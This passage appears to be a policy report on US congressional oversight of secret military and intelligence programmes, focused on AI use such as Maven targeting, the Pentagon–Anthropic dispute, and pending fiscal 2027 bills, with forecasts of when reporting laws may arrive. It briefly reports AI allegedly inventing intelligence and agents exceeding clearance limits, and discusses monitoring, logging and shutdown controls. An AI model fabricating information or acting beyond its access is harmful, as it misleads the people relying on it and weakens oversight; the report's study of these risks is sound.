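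Three days after dismissing the inspectors general, Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose 2014 report had undercut the case for collecting phone records in bulk. That left one member, too few for the board to open new investigations. Judge Reggie Walton, who had once presided over the FISA court, ruled that removing two of the members was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his ruling.

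The administration also restricted what it told Congress directly. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and news organisations obtained an early intelligence assessment that the damage was limited. The White House responded by planning to put less material on a computer system that agencies use to share secrets with Congress. Officials pointed out that the assessment had appeared there shortly before the leak, but they offered no public evidence that anyone in Congress had leaked it. In September the Pentagon cancelled a classified visit by Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, to an agency that analyses satellite images. A far-right activist close to Trump had attacked the visit online.

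On 15 October 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and his deputy ordered Pentagon staff to get approval from a central office before communicating with Congress. The order covered even the heads of the armed services and the regional commanders, who had managed many of their own contacts. The Pentagon said it wanted its answers to be more accurate and consistent. A large department has some reason to want that, but congressional aides often learn which questions to ask from informal conversations.

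None of these steps repealed a reporting law. In 2019 Trump had cancelled the public count of civilian deaths from drone strikes just as easily, because an executive order had created it.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

Congress tried to regain some oversight through its annual defence and intelligence bills. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets both chambers' defence bills as attempts to check the Pentagon after a year of disputes over the war with Iran and the firing of senior officers. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June after "politically charged debates" (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The Senate bill relies more on new reports and on limiting officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Many of those provisions concern how the Pentagon buys equipment, so Congress would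 learn little from them about secret operations. The defence bill was "almost done" when POGO reviewed it.

The Senate's intelligence bill deals more directly with secrecy. It would require agencies to tell the intelligence committees when they use certain powers to declassify information, when they refer a current or former employee for prosecution, and when they materially reduce intelligence support to Israel, Ukraine or Taiwan. Inspectors general would have seven days to explain to a whistleblower how to contact the committees securely. The Senate Intelligence Committee also ordered yearly reports on people who receive access to secrets without the usual vetting, the first covering 2017 to 2026.

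The same bill would reduce the Senate's own power by ending confirmation for the chief lawyers of the CIA and of the director of national intelligence. These lawyers advise on whether secret activities are legal. The bill would also end confirmation for the directors of the national centres for counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Ron Wyden called it a "dramatic retreat" from oversight. In May the committee had rejected his whistleblower protections 9 to 8, with every Republican against, although it had approved some of them in earlier bills for as long as five years.

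Wyden had also filed two amendments about secret activities that troubled him. Cotton, the chair, ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and Republicans upheld the ruling 9 to 8. Wyden said he had submitted them five days before the meeting and could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years there. Most Democrats still supported the bill, which the committee approved 14 to 3. Wyden and Martin Heinrich both voted no. They objected to the activities themselves and to the lack of debate, but could not tell the public what the activities were.

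### Leaks, speed and the Constitution

Presidents usually justify keeping secrets from Congress by citing the risk of leaks. After Carter hid the 1980 hostage rescue, a senior Republican on the Senate committee agreed with him: "The more people you tell, the more danger there is of losing life." Bayh answered that any member who leaked the plan "would be hung up by his thumbs". The danger to life is a strong argument for secrecy about a rescue that will be over in days.

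The negotiators who wrote the 1991 law expected a president who restricted notice to Congress to restrict knowledge within the executive just as tightly. That is a fair test, and the Trump administration's complaints about Congress look weak by that standard. In March 2025, senior officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss an imminent attack in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist. Members of Congress have leaked too, as Michael Harrington did over Chile, but many more people in the executive know its secrets.

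The administration did not tell congressional leaders before US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas in January 2026. Trump said that Congress tended to leak, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the mission depended on conditions that officials could not predict days ahead. Uncertain timing is a real problem, but calling the Gang of Eight takes minutes, and uncertain timing cannot justify keeping a programme from most of a committee for four years. Urgency also does not entitle a president to stop at the Gang of Eight, because the Congressional Research Service points out that late notice of a covert action must go to the full committees.

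The constitutional argument is harder to test. Presidents of both parties have claimed that their command of the armed forces and responsibility for foreign policy let them withhold notice in some cases, and the courts have not settled the dispute, which the 1991 law left open. The claim is most persuasive when a president delays notice of an operation for a few days to protect the people carrying it out. It is much weaker when a president dismisses an inspector general without notice, because Congress created the office by statute and a month's warning would not have exposed any operation.

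## What oversight of AI in defence and intelligence does Congress have now?

The Pentagon must report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Analysts and commanders also use frontier AI to sort intelligence and find targets. To oversee these uses, Congress relies mostly on general reporting rules that do not mention AI. Bills for fiscal 2027 would add reporting rules specific to AI, but none had become law by 3 December 2026.

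### From Maven to frontier models

In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven because analysts could not keep up with the video from drones. The military trained software to pick out vehicles, people and buildings. Congress paid for the project, but few outsiders knew which companies were working on it. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported that Google was one of them. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the company decided not to renew its contract.

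Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, later became the main contractor. Maven grew from a tool for labelling video into a system that puts satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence on one screen and suggests targets. In March 2026 Reuters reported that the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, had ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", an established programme with its own long-term funding. The armed services and appropriations committees can question such a programme every year, as they did the stealth bomber, but its budget will not show them how many of the suggested targets were wrong.

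Language models followed in late 2024, when Anthropic made its model, Claude, available on classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Members of Congress could read about these deals in press releases. But a legislator who knows that the Pentagon has bought a model still knows little about how officers use it, because the same model can translate a document, write computer code or help plan a raid.

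### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write permission for "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions for Claude: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use a product within the law.

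Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks the same night. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute.

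The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected officials, not a company, should set the limits on military power. But at the time the law set few limits on either disputed use. No statute banned fully autonomous weapons, and agencies could buy records about Americans from commercial data brokers without a warrant and analyse them with AI. Congress could have settled these questions but had not, so Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating over them.

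Congress learned much of this from the press. On 13 February the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The senior Republicans and Democrats on the Senate's armed services committee and defence spending subcommittee privately urged both sides to keep talking, but only after the dispute had become public. In March the *Washington Post* reported that Maven, with Claude built into it, was helping select targets in the war with Iran. House Democrats then wrote to Hegseth to ask whether AI had helped select the Iranian school that a February strike hit.

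One of the statutes behind the supply-chain designation requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees when it excludes a supplier, but no law required anyone to tell the committees earlier that the Pentagon and a supplier disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### What the law already requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before full development begins and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is executive policy, a secretary of defense can rewrite it without asking Congress. Congress has responded with three rules that require reports to its defence committees.

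| Law | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal 2024 defence act | Changes to Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days |
| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 defence act | Lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed | Periodically until the end of 2029 |
| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 defence act | Waivers of the directive's requirements | After granting a waiver |

Under these rules, the committees would learn if the Pentagon loosened its policy or skipped a review. They would learn little about Maven, because it recommends targets to people and does not fire weapons itself. An officer who approves dozens of its suggestions in an hour may depend heavily on the software, but the weapon used in the strike is not autonomous.

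Other sections of the same acts deal with AI more broadly. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act makes it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act created a Pentagon team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, and Section 1535 set up a committee of senior officials to study how AI far more capable than today's might affect the military, with a report due to Congress by 31 January 2027.

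The intelligence acts focus more on managing and protecting AI than on informing Congress about it. Section 6702 of the fiscal 2023 act provides for guidance under which each agency keeps an inventory of its AI uses. Section 6504 of the fiscal 2025 act covers the National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which works to protect AI systems from attack. Section 6604 of the fiscal 2026 act requires agencies to remove certain Chinese software, notably DeepSeek's AI products, from national security systems.

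The older rules on covert action, sensitive strikes and intelligence failures still apply when agencies use AI. But officials decide which failures are significant enough to report, and none of these rules requires them to mention that they used AI.

### The Senate intelligence bill

The most detailed proposals for intelligence agencies are in S. 4615, which the Senate intelligence committee sent to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote several of them. He wanted Congress to build in safeguards "before problems arise", according to his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. The bill's section 702 concerns AI in targeting and is unrelated to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

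Section 705 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would come closest to a notification rule for AI. The director of national intelligence would have to send the intelligence committees a classified report within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every 180 days after that. Each report would describe any "novel use" of AI that an agency was considering for the coming year, including its risks, any safeguards, the tests done so far and the tests still needed. A use would count as novel if the agency had not listed the capability in its inventory, if it broke a restriction in that inventory, or if executive policy classed it as "high-impact". The requirement would expire on 1 October 2032.

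Section 705 would give the committees a chance to object before an agency began using a system, but it has no waiting period like the 30 days for a new special access programme. Suppose the director sends a report in February, and in March an agency decides to let an AI system rank people for surveillance. The agency could start using the system in April, and the next report would not be due until August. That report might leave the system out, because the section, read literally, requires it to cover only uses that agencies are still "considering".

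The definition also lets a president change which uses count as high-impact without going to Congress. If an agency replaced an old model with a far more capable one, it might decide that its inventory already covered the capability, and the bill is unclear on whether that would be correct.

Section 702 of the bill would require a single review of how intelligence agencies use AI to inform "targeting decisions with lethal effects". The director would have 60 days to examine the agencies' policies and 90 days to examine their practices. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, would study how frontier models could introduce bias or errors, where those errors would arise and how to catch them.

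Within 180 days, the committees would receive a report, which would be unclassified except for any classified annex. It would have to name the AI tools, explain how much autonomy each has, and state whether a person must check its output before it goes to others. It would also have to say whether users learn about a tool's limits, such as the date its training data ends. The committees could then ask more precise questions than whether a human was involved. But agencies may change tools soon after the review, and the bill does not require another one.

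Section 706 is meant to help the people who receive the intelligence. The director would have 60 days to write a policy on labelling AI output that could help in lethal targeting. Each label would have to identify the system, state what it did and name someone who could answer questions. Kelly's office expects the labels to reach military personnel, who could then check the information again. But the bill only requires the label to stay visible to anyone who uses the data "on a system of the intelligence community", so a targeting officer working on a purely military network might never see it.

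Section 703 covers agentic AI, meaning systems that choose and can directly carry out a series of steps towards a goal, for example by searching databases or changing files. An agent working for several people could blur the limits that clearances and need-to-know rules set for each of them. The director would have a year to review whether existing access controls are adequate, including whether agencies can trace each action an agent takes to a cleared person. Until then, the director could not let outside departments use intelligence agencies' information in agentic systems.

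The director would then issue guidance for AI agents, and would have to consider requiring logs of what they do, ways to reverse unauthorised actions, and continuous monitoring, but could decide against any of them. Agencies would also have to track incidents that compromised the security or reliability of their AI systems, but section 703 does not require them to send those records to Congress.

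Other parts of the bill would give the committees more research. One would fund studies of how AI could lead to accidental escalation with another country, for instance by misreading satellite images when nobody has time to check them. Another would provide for a study of what happens when hostile AI systems interact with American ones. The Senate Intelligence Committee explained in August that the bill would also require a risk assessment at least 90 days before the commerce secretary licensed certain AI exports.

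### The House intelligence bill

The House intelligence committee put more emphasis on getting AI to the agencies. Its version would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions and strengthen the AI Security Center, according to the committee's summary. The summary lists no equivalent to the Senate's rules on targeting, novel uses or labels. The unclassified bill does not give the amount of the increase, so most members would have to consult the classified material to learn how much they were voting to spend.

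The House bill would also establish by law a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. Avril Haines, President Biden's director of national intelligence, appointed one, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that no statute provides for the post and that it is unclear whether anyone now holds it. The Senate bill would give this officer several duties, including reviewing how agencies test AI. If Congress adopted those duties without the House's provision for the post, the director could choose not to assign them to a specific official.

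A less prominent part of the House bill, which may matter as much for oversight, directs agencies to give the committees the full cost of every programme. This could help the committees find AI systems in the budget. The bill describes the amount of intelligence money that agencies do not document in their budget papers to the committees as "significant". It would also give Congress more information about what agencies spend on commercially available data. Such data was part of the argument over domestic surveillance in the Anthropic dispute, though knowing the cost would not reveal whom an agency was looking for.

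### The Senate defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own rules for AI on 10 June 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, S. 4784. The rules largely follow a bill that Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier. Reed is the senior Democrat on the committee and Coons is the senior Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee. Both had urged the Pentagon and Anthropic to keep negotiating. The Republican majority accepted their text. The defence bill also includes much of a bill by Senator Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

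The committee's text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text would also write into law Directive 3000.09's requirement that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the directive has never clearly defined.

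The bill is meant to make the phrase more concrete. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to supply enough data for them to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. It would have to comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. The bill would also put the directive's review process into law, so a secretary of defense could no longer abolish it alone.

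After a strike like the one on the Iranian school, target selection records could show investigators what information the software had, what it recommended and whether anyone questioned it. The "logic" may be harder to record for a frontier model, because its written explanation may not match how it reached its answer. The committees would also have to obtain the records, and the Pentagon has spent more than a year resisting their requests for files on the boat strikes.

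The bill would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A record of near misses could show the same fault appearing in several units before anyone dies, whereas an inquiry after a disaster examines one event. The Pentagon's independent test office would check whether systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

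The text would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023. The ban in the text would go further than the policy statement Congress adopted in 2024, but it would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid that use.

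The committee's text only partly addresses the Anthropic dispute. It covers human control of weapons in some detail, but the Arms Control Association found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. One reason may be that the intelligence and judiciary committees handle most surveillance law.

### Not yet law

None of these proposals was in force on 3 December 2026. In July a vote to begin debate on the Senate defence bill failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against when the bill needed 60, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats were protesting against the war with Iran, so the AI rules were held up by a dispute that had little to do with them. Democrats opposed the House's bill for the same reason, and it passed by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to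 *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). The previous year's act had passed 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

The bills could still pass before the end of the year. On 3 December John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, took a first step towards combining the defence bill with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that he thought negotiators were close enough to agreement for the defence bill to pass, and that the text of a deal might appear that weekend. Congress passed the last two intelligence acts as part of the defence act, so S. 4615 could take the same route. Until the negotiators publish a final text, nobody outside the talks can know which AI sections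 have survived. If Congress runs out of time, the bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Democratic chairs will decide whether to revive them.

### The White House accord

The executive has made its own voluntary arrangement with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

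Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These deadlines concern how companies manage their own work, not what the Pentagon or the CIA does with the models, though outside auditors might find faults in a model before an agency adopts it. Because the agreement is voluntary, it gives no congressional committee a legal right to the auditors' findings. Committees could ask the companies for the findings or issue a subpoena. A later president could drop the agreement without a vote in Congress.

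### What no committee has a right to hear

Under current law, an agency can put a new frontier model on a classified network, or replace one model with another that behaves differently, without specifically notifying Congress. If the model is part of a new special access programme, the defence committees must be told about the programme, but the notice need not describe the model. Budget documents may show the purchase later, though a large contract for software or cloud computing can cover many models and uses.

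The same is true of the terms on which a company supplies its model. The Pentagon can negotiate limits on surveillance or weapons, and later remove them, without sending the contract to the committees. This matters more when no statute sets limits, because the contract may then contain the only written ones. Members learned about Anthropic's two exceptions because the negotiations broke down in public. If the company had quietly given them up, Congress might not have known they existed.

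After a sensitive strike, the 48-hour notice need not mention whether software suggested the target, how long an officer had to check the suggestion, or whether anyone had doubts. The committees would have to ask, and the Pentagon could answer slowly or incompletely, as it did with questions about the survivors of the September 2025 boat strike. Similarly, a finding for a covert action must disclose who will take part but not which AI tools they will use.

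Test results and most mistakes can also stay inside an agency. An analyst might notice that a model had invented a source or confused two people with the same name, and correct the report before anyone acted on it. Nobody would have to count that as a significant intelligence failure, even if it happened every week. The Senate's repository would collect such near misses for the military, and its intelligence bill would have agencies track security failures in AI systems. But intelligence agencies might still not record an invented source if it did not involve a security breach.

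## How far does this history predict what will happen with AI?

Earlier secret programmes are only a rough guide to AI, because AI differs from bombers and wiretaps in ways that affect oversight. Some of these differences should get Congress involved sooner, but others could leave it with rules under which it learns very little.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has made the best-known argument that AI will make secret decisions harder to oversee. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes national security as one black box, because secrecy hides its decisions from outsiders. An AI model is a second black box, because its users and even its programmers generally cannot trace how it reached a recommendation. When an agency relies on such a model, its officials cannot fully explain a decision that legislators already cannot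 see.

*Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her 2025 book published by the Miller Center, describes the practical effects. A government lawyer may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a model, or whether someone obtained the data unlawfully. Officials have made mistakes with simpler systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the FISA court. AI also makes it harder to decide who is to blame. After a drone strike, outsiders may not know whether the CIA or the military fired. If AI chose the target badly, they must also ask whether the officer, the agency or the supplier was at fault.

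Deeks also thinks AI may weaken two informal checks on the executive, leaks and disputes between agencies. She may well be right, because if software does the work of many analysts, fewer people will know enough to object or to call a reporter. Leaks and press reports preceded most of the laws on covert action and surveillance, so fewer leaks would delay oversight.

Her main proposal is a law on high-risk AI modelled on the covert action statute. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, agrees with her about the problem but questions whether that model fits. Notification rules assume separate, identifiable actions, while a system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which AI-assisted decisions it wanted to be told about, and Patel doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to judge the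 information they received.

A different objection is that the second box, the AI system itself, need not be so opaque. Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a blog post about one of Deeks's lectures, argues that engineers can build AI systems that explain their decisions when asked. Some systems can do this reliably, but a language model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

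The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 suggests that secrecy has so far been a bigger obstacle to oversight than the difficulty of understanding AI models. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites press reports that an analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site no longer looked like a naval facility. Other reports attribute the strike to an AI targeting platform that used outdated map data. If those reports are right, investigators could find the error by checking dates and records, without understanding how the model worked. Congress could not make even those checks, because senators were still asking in July for the report that the Pentagon's investigators had submitted in April.

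### How AI differs from earlier technologies

According to Lawfare, Deeks thinks states should base international rules for national security AI on how they handle cyber operations rather than on nuclear arms control. Cyber operations are also the closest comparison for congressional oversight. Like AI, they depend on software that outsiders cannot see and that may run for months, whereas an atomic bomb needed enormous factories. Congress required reports on cyber operations within about three years, which suggests that oversight of AI would also come early. But AI differs in several ways from both cyber operations and the older cases.

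Private companies develop the leading models mainly for commercial customers. This makes early exposure more likely, because employees and executives can object in public, as Google's staff did over Project Maven and as Anthropic did in 2026. But companies may still not restrain the government. The cable companies secretly helped the NSA copy telegrams for 30 years. Patel expects little restraint from AI companies, which promote military AI as a national necessity and often warn against regulation. If one company objects, the Pentagon can also turn to a competitor. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

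Much of the technology is also public, which should bring oversight sooner. About 1.5 million Pentagon workers use GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and legislators can try similar models themselves. But this may achieve little, because a committee can know that a technology exists without knowing what an agency is doing with it. Congress took 11 years to require notice of individual drone strikes, although the public knew about the drone programme almost from the start.

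One model can also serve many purposes, which makes rules harder to write. Notification rules usually apply to events, such as a strike or the start of a new programme, but most of what officers do with a model would not interest legislators. Different committees would claim oversight of different uses, as they did with drones.

Models change faster than Congress can write rules. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using them about seven months earlier. A yearly report on AI could describe a model that the agency had already replaced, whereas the stealth bomber changed little from one report to the next. This would make the reports less useful, though Congress could still pass a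 rule.

AI systems may also act without a person choosing each step. The covert action law depends on a president making and signing a decision, but a cyber agent might take hundreds of steps after an officer switches it on. In a lecture described in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), Deeks warned that opposing cyber tools could escalate a clash into a wider conflict "almost accidentally". With fewer human decisions to report, useful rules are likely to come later, unless such an accident shocks Congress into acting.

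The Pentagon must report a strike on a named person to Congress within 48 hours, and since 2017 the same deadline has applied to sensitive cyber operations. US law still has a gap for operations that the Pentagon considers low risk, and for autonomous tools that it has deployed but that have not yet had an effect. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) overstates this gap when it says that the Pentagon can cover a whole quarter of cyber operations in one briefing.

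Finally, company secrecy adds to state secrecy. Deeks points out that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, does not apply to contractors, and that the public generally cannot read their contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". The added secrecy should delay oversight, though perhaps not by much, because a committee can subpoena a company. Some cable executives testified about SHAMROCK despite President Ford's objections.

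On balance, these differences point towards early rules about AI in general and much later rules about particular uses.

### Two starting dates

In the seven historical cases, the first statute aimed at a programme came between 3 and 33 years after the programme's secret start. The table below adds those delays to two possible starting dates for AI, the launch of Project Maven in April 2017 and the first known classified use of a frontier language model, Claude, in late 2024. The resulting dates are for a law requiring agencies to tell named committees about their uses of AI, beyond autonomous weapons, either beforehand or on a fixed schedule. Regular reports count because the first cyber rule required only quarterly briefings.

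| If AI takes as long as | Delay | Counting from Maven | Counting from late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 3 years | 2020 | 2027 |
| Atomic energy | 4 years | 2021 | 2028 |
| Post-2001 surveillance | 7 years | 2024 | 2031 |
| Stealth aircraft (the median) | 10 years | 2027 | 2034 |
| Armed drones | 11 years | 2028 | 2035 |
| Covert action | 27 years | 2044 | 2051 |
| SHAMROCK | 33 years | 2050 | 2057 |

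If the count starts with Maven, the three shortest delays have already passed without such a law. Two of the other four would run out by the end of 2028, which gives a crude probability of 50 per cent that Congress will act by then. If the count starts in late 2024, none of the seven delays has passed and two would run out by the end of 2028, which gives 29 per cent. The later starting date moves the median from 2027 to 2034.

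Maven is the better starting point for AI in targeting, since today's system grew out of it. The later date is better for uses that became practical only with language models, such as agents that search intelligence databases by themselves.

The answer depends just as much on what counts as oversight. In December 2023 Congress required the Pentagon to report changes to its policy on autonomous weapons, though this requirement does not cover Maven itself. If it counts, oversight arrived 6 years and 8 months after Maven began, sooner than in five of the seven cases.

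### Forecasts

The probabilities below are rough judgements inferred from the historical delays and the bills now in Congress. None comes from Deeks or another published source.

| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress requires regular reports on uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons | 75% | End of 2028 | A statute names the committees and the schedule |
| That requirement arrives in an annual defence act | 90%, if Congress passes it | End of 2028 | The act that contains it, including any intelligence act attached |
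| Most new reports on the Pentagon's AI go only to the defence committees | 85% | End of 2028 | A count of the recipients named in new statutes |
| Congress requires notice of individual AI uses within days | 40% | End of 2030 | A statute sets a deadline for each use |
| A reported failure or abuse prompts that notice rule | 65%, if Congress passes it | End of 2030 | The sponsors or the committee's report name the incident |
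| Agencies first weaken the reporting requirement by reading it narrowly | 50%, if Congress passes it | End of 2030 | A member, inspector general or auditor says that an agency left out a use, before any report of another kind of evasion |

The first probability is well above the 29 and 50 per cent that the historical delays suggest, because the Senate's intelligence bill already contains such a rule. If the bill fails, supporters can try again in 2027 and 2028.

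Congress will probably take longer to require notice of individual uses of AI than to require regular reports. It took almost five years to move from regular briefings to notice of individual operations for cyber, and less than two years for drones. If Congress first requires regular reports on AI in 2027 and the gap is similar, it would require notice of individual uses between 2029 and 2032.

#### The trigger

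The most likely trigger for the stricter rule is a press report about a failed military operation, and there are already two candidates. In September 2026 three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the Minab strike and an interdiction that the military called off. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), their letter cited public reports that AI might have invented information in intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific distributed. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that two House Democrats wrote in another letter that the military had prepared to intercept a misidentified ship and could have started a war with China. Both letters relied on press reports, so the press is still alerting legislators to problems,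 as it did over Chile in 1974.

The history gives some reason to doubt that the Minab strike will be enough to make Congress pass a law, because Congress usually acted faster when the people harmed were in the United States. A disclosure that an agency had used AI to search through Americans' messages could therefore produce a law sooner than another strike abroad. About 40 points of the table's 65 per cent are for a failed operation, and 25 are for surveillance of Americans. The other 35 per cent is for a rule that Congress copies from another field without citing an incident, as it did for cyber operations.

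Handrinos reports that Deeks also predicted Congress would keep taking small steps unless a major crisis led to larger change.

#### The committees

Many committees already have an interest in AI. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, Reed on its armed services committee and Coons on its defence spending subcommittee. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, who wrote the House letter, are the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees. They also asked about reports that Trump had spent hours consulting Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Common Cause (2026) published a February 2026 letter about the Pentagon's AI to leaders of the armed services and intelligence committees.

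The armed services committees will probably get most of the new reports, because they write the defence act and have had nearly all the earlier ones sent to them. The intelligence committees will claim jurisdiction over the CIA and the other agencies they oversee. The judiciary and oversight committees can hold public hearings, but they do not receive regular notices of strikes or covert actions. Deeks has suggested a joint committee on AI. The chance that Congress will create one with power over bills by the end of 2028 is about 5 per cent, because it would take work from existing committees. Congress did not face that obstacle when it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946, because no existing committee controlled atomic energy.

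#### Piecemeal rules in defence acts

Congress has added a rule on autonomous weapons in each of the last three annual defence acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees of a waiver within 30 days. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI laws, notes that each notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's duration. The same act added legal reviews to the yearly report on deployed weapons that Congress had required the year before. Congress built up its rules for cyber operations in much the same way between 2013 and 2019.

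The next reporting rules may not inform Congress directly. A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report serious security incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. Serious incidents would include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Congressional committees would still have to ask for the information.

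#### The first form of erosion

Safeguards that depend only on the president have already begun to disappear. A national security memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year, and Patel suggested publishing summaries of those lists. By September 2026 the Trump administration had revoked the memorandum. Warner, Reed and Coons criticised that decision in their letter.

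A president cannot revoke a statute, so agencies are more likely to read one narrowly. An agency could decide that an upgraded model is not a new use, or that a system merely "supports" a decision. The Pentagon did the same with a reporting law when it left out cyber activities. Malik and colleagues identify this weakness in their proposed 72-hour notice rule. If the duty to notify depends on an internal finding, officials can avoid it by never making the finding.

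Oversight could also erode in other ways. A president could notify only the Gang of Eight of a covert action that used AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses this exception in connection with first strikes that powerful AI might make possible. Reports could also arrive on time but contain little information. Hale describes Pentagon officials boasting that they use AI to write reports to Congress. That might help a department with many overdue reports, but it would also let an official meet a deadline without thinking much about the answer.

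The test for narrow reading will miss some cases, because an agency that leaves out a secret use may never be caught.

### The case for earlier oversight

The pattern could fail because Congress acts much sooner than it did in most earlier cases. If Congress passes the Senate's reporting rule this month, it will have acted about two years after Claude reached classified networks, faster than in any of the seven cases. It wrote its first rules on autonomous weapons without a scandal over their use. Republicans have accepted much of the Democrats' text on military AI, and LawAI says the annual defence act has "a key role to play in shaping AI policy". Committees also have the same incentives that led them to write early rules for stealth aircraft and cyber operations, since AI involves a lot of money and no committee clearly controls it yet.

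Democrats will also control both chambers from January 2027 (Viviani 2026, *Democrats win House and Senate*). Their chairs will be able to issue subpoenas for the Minab investigation and for AI contracts. If Raskin and Garcia become chairs, they can require answers that until now they could only request. Divided government had no clear effect on covert action in the best statistical study, but subpoenas could help investigators obtain records that the Pentagon has withheld.

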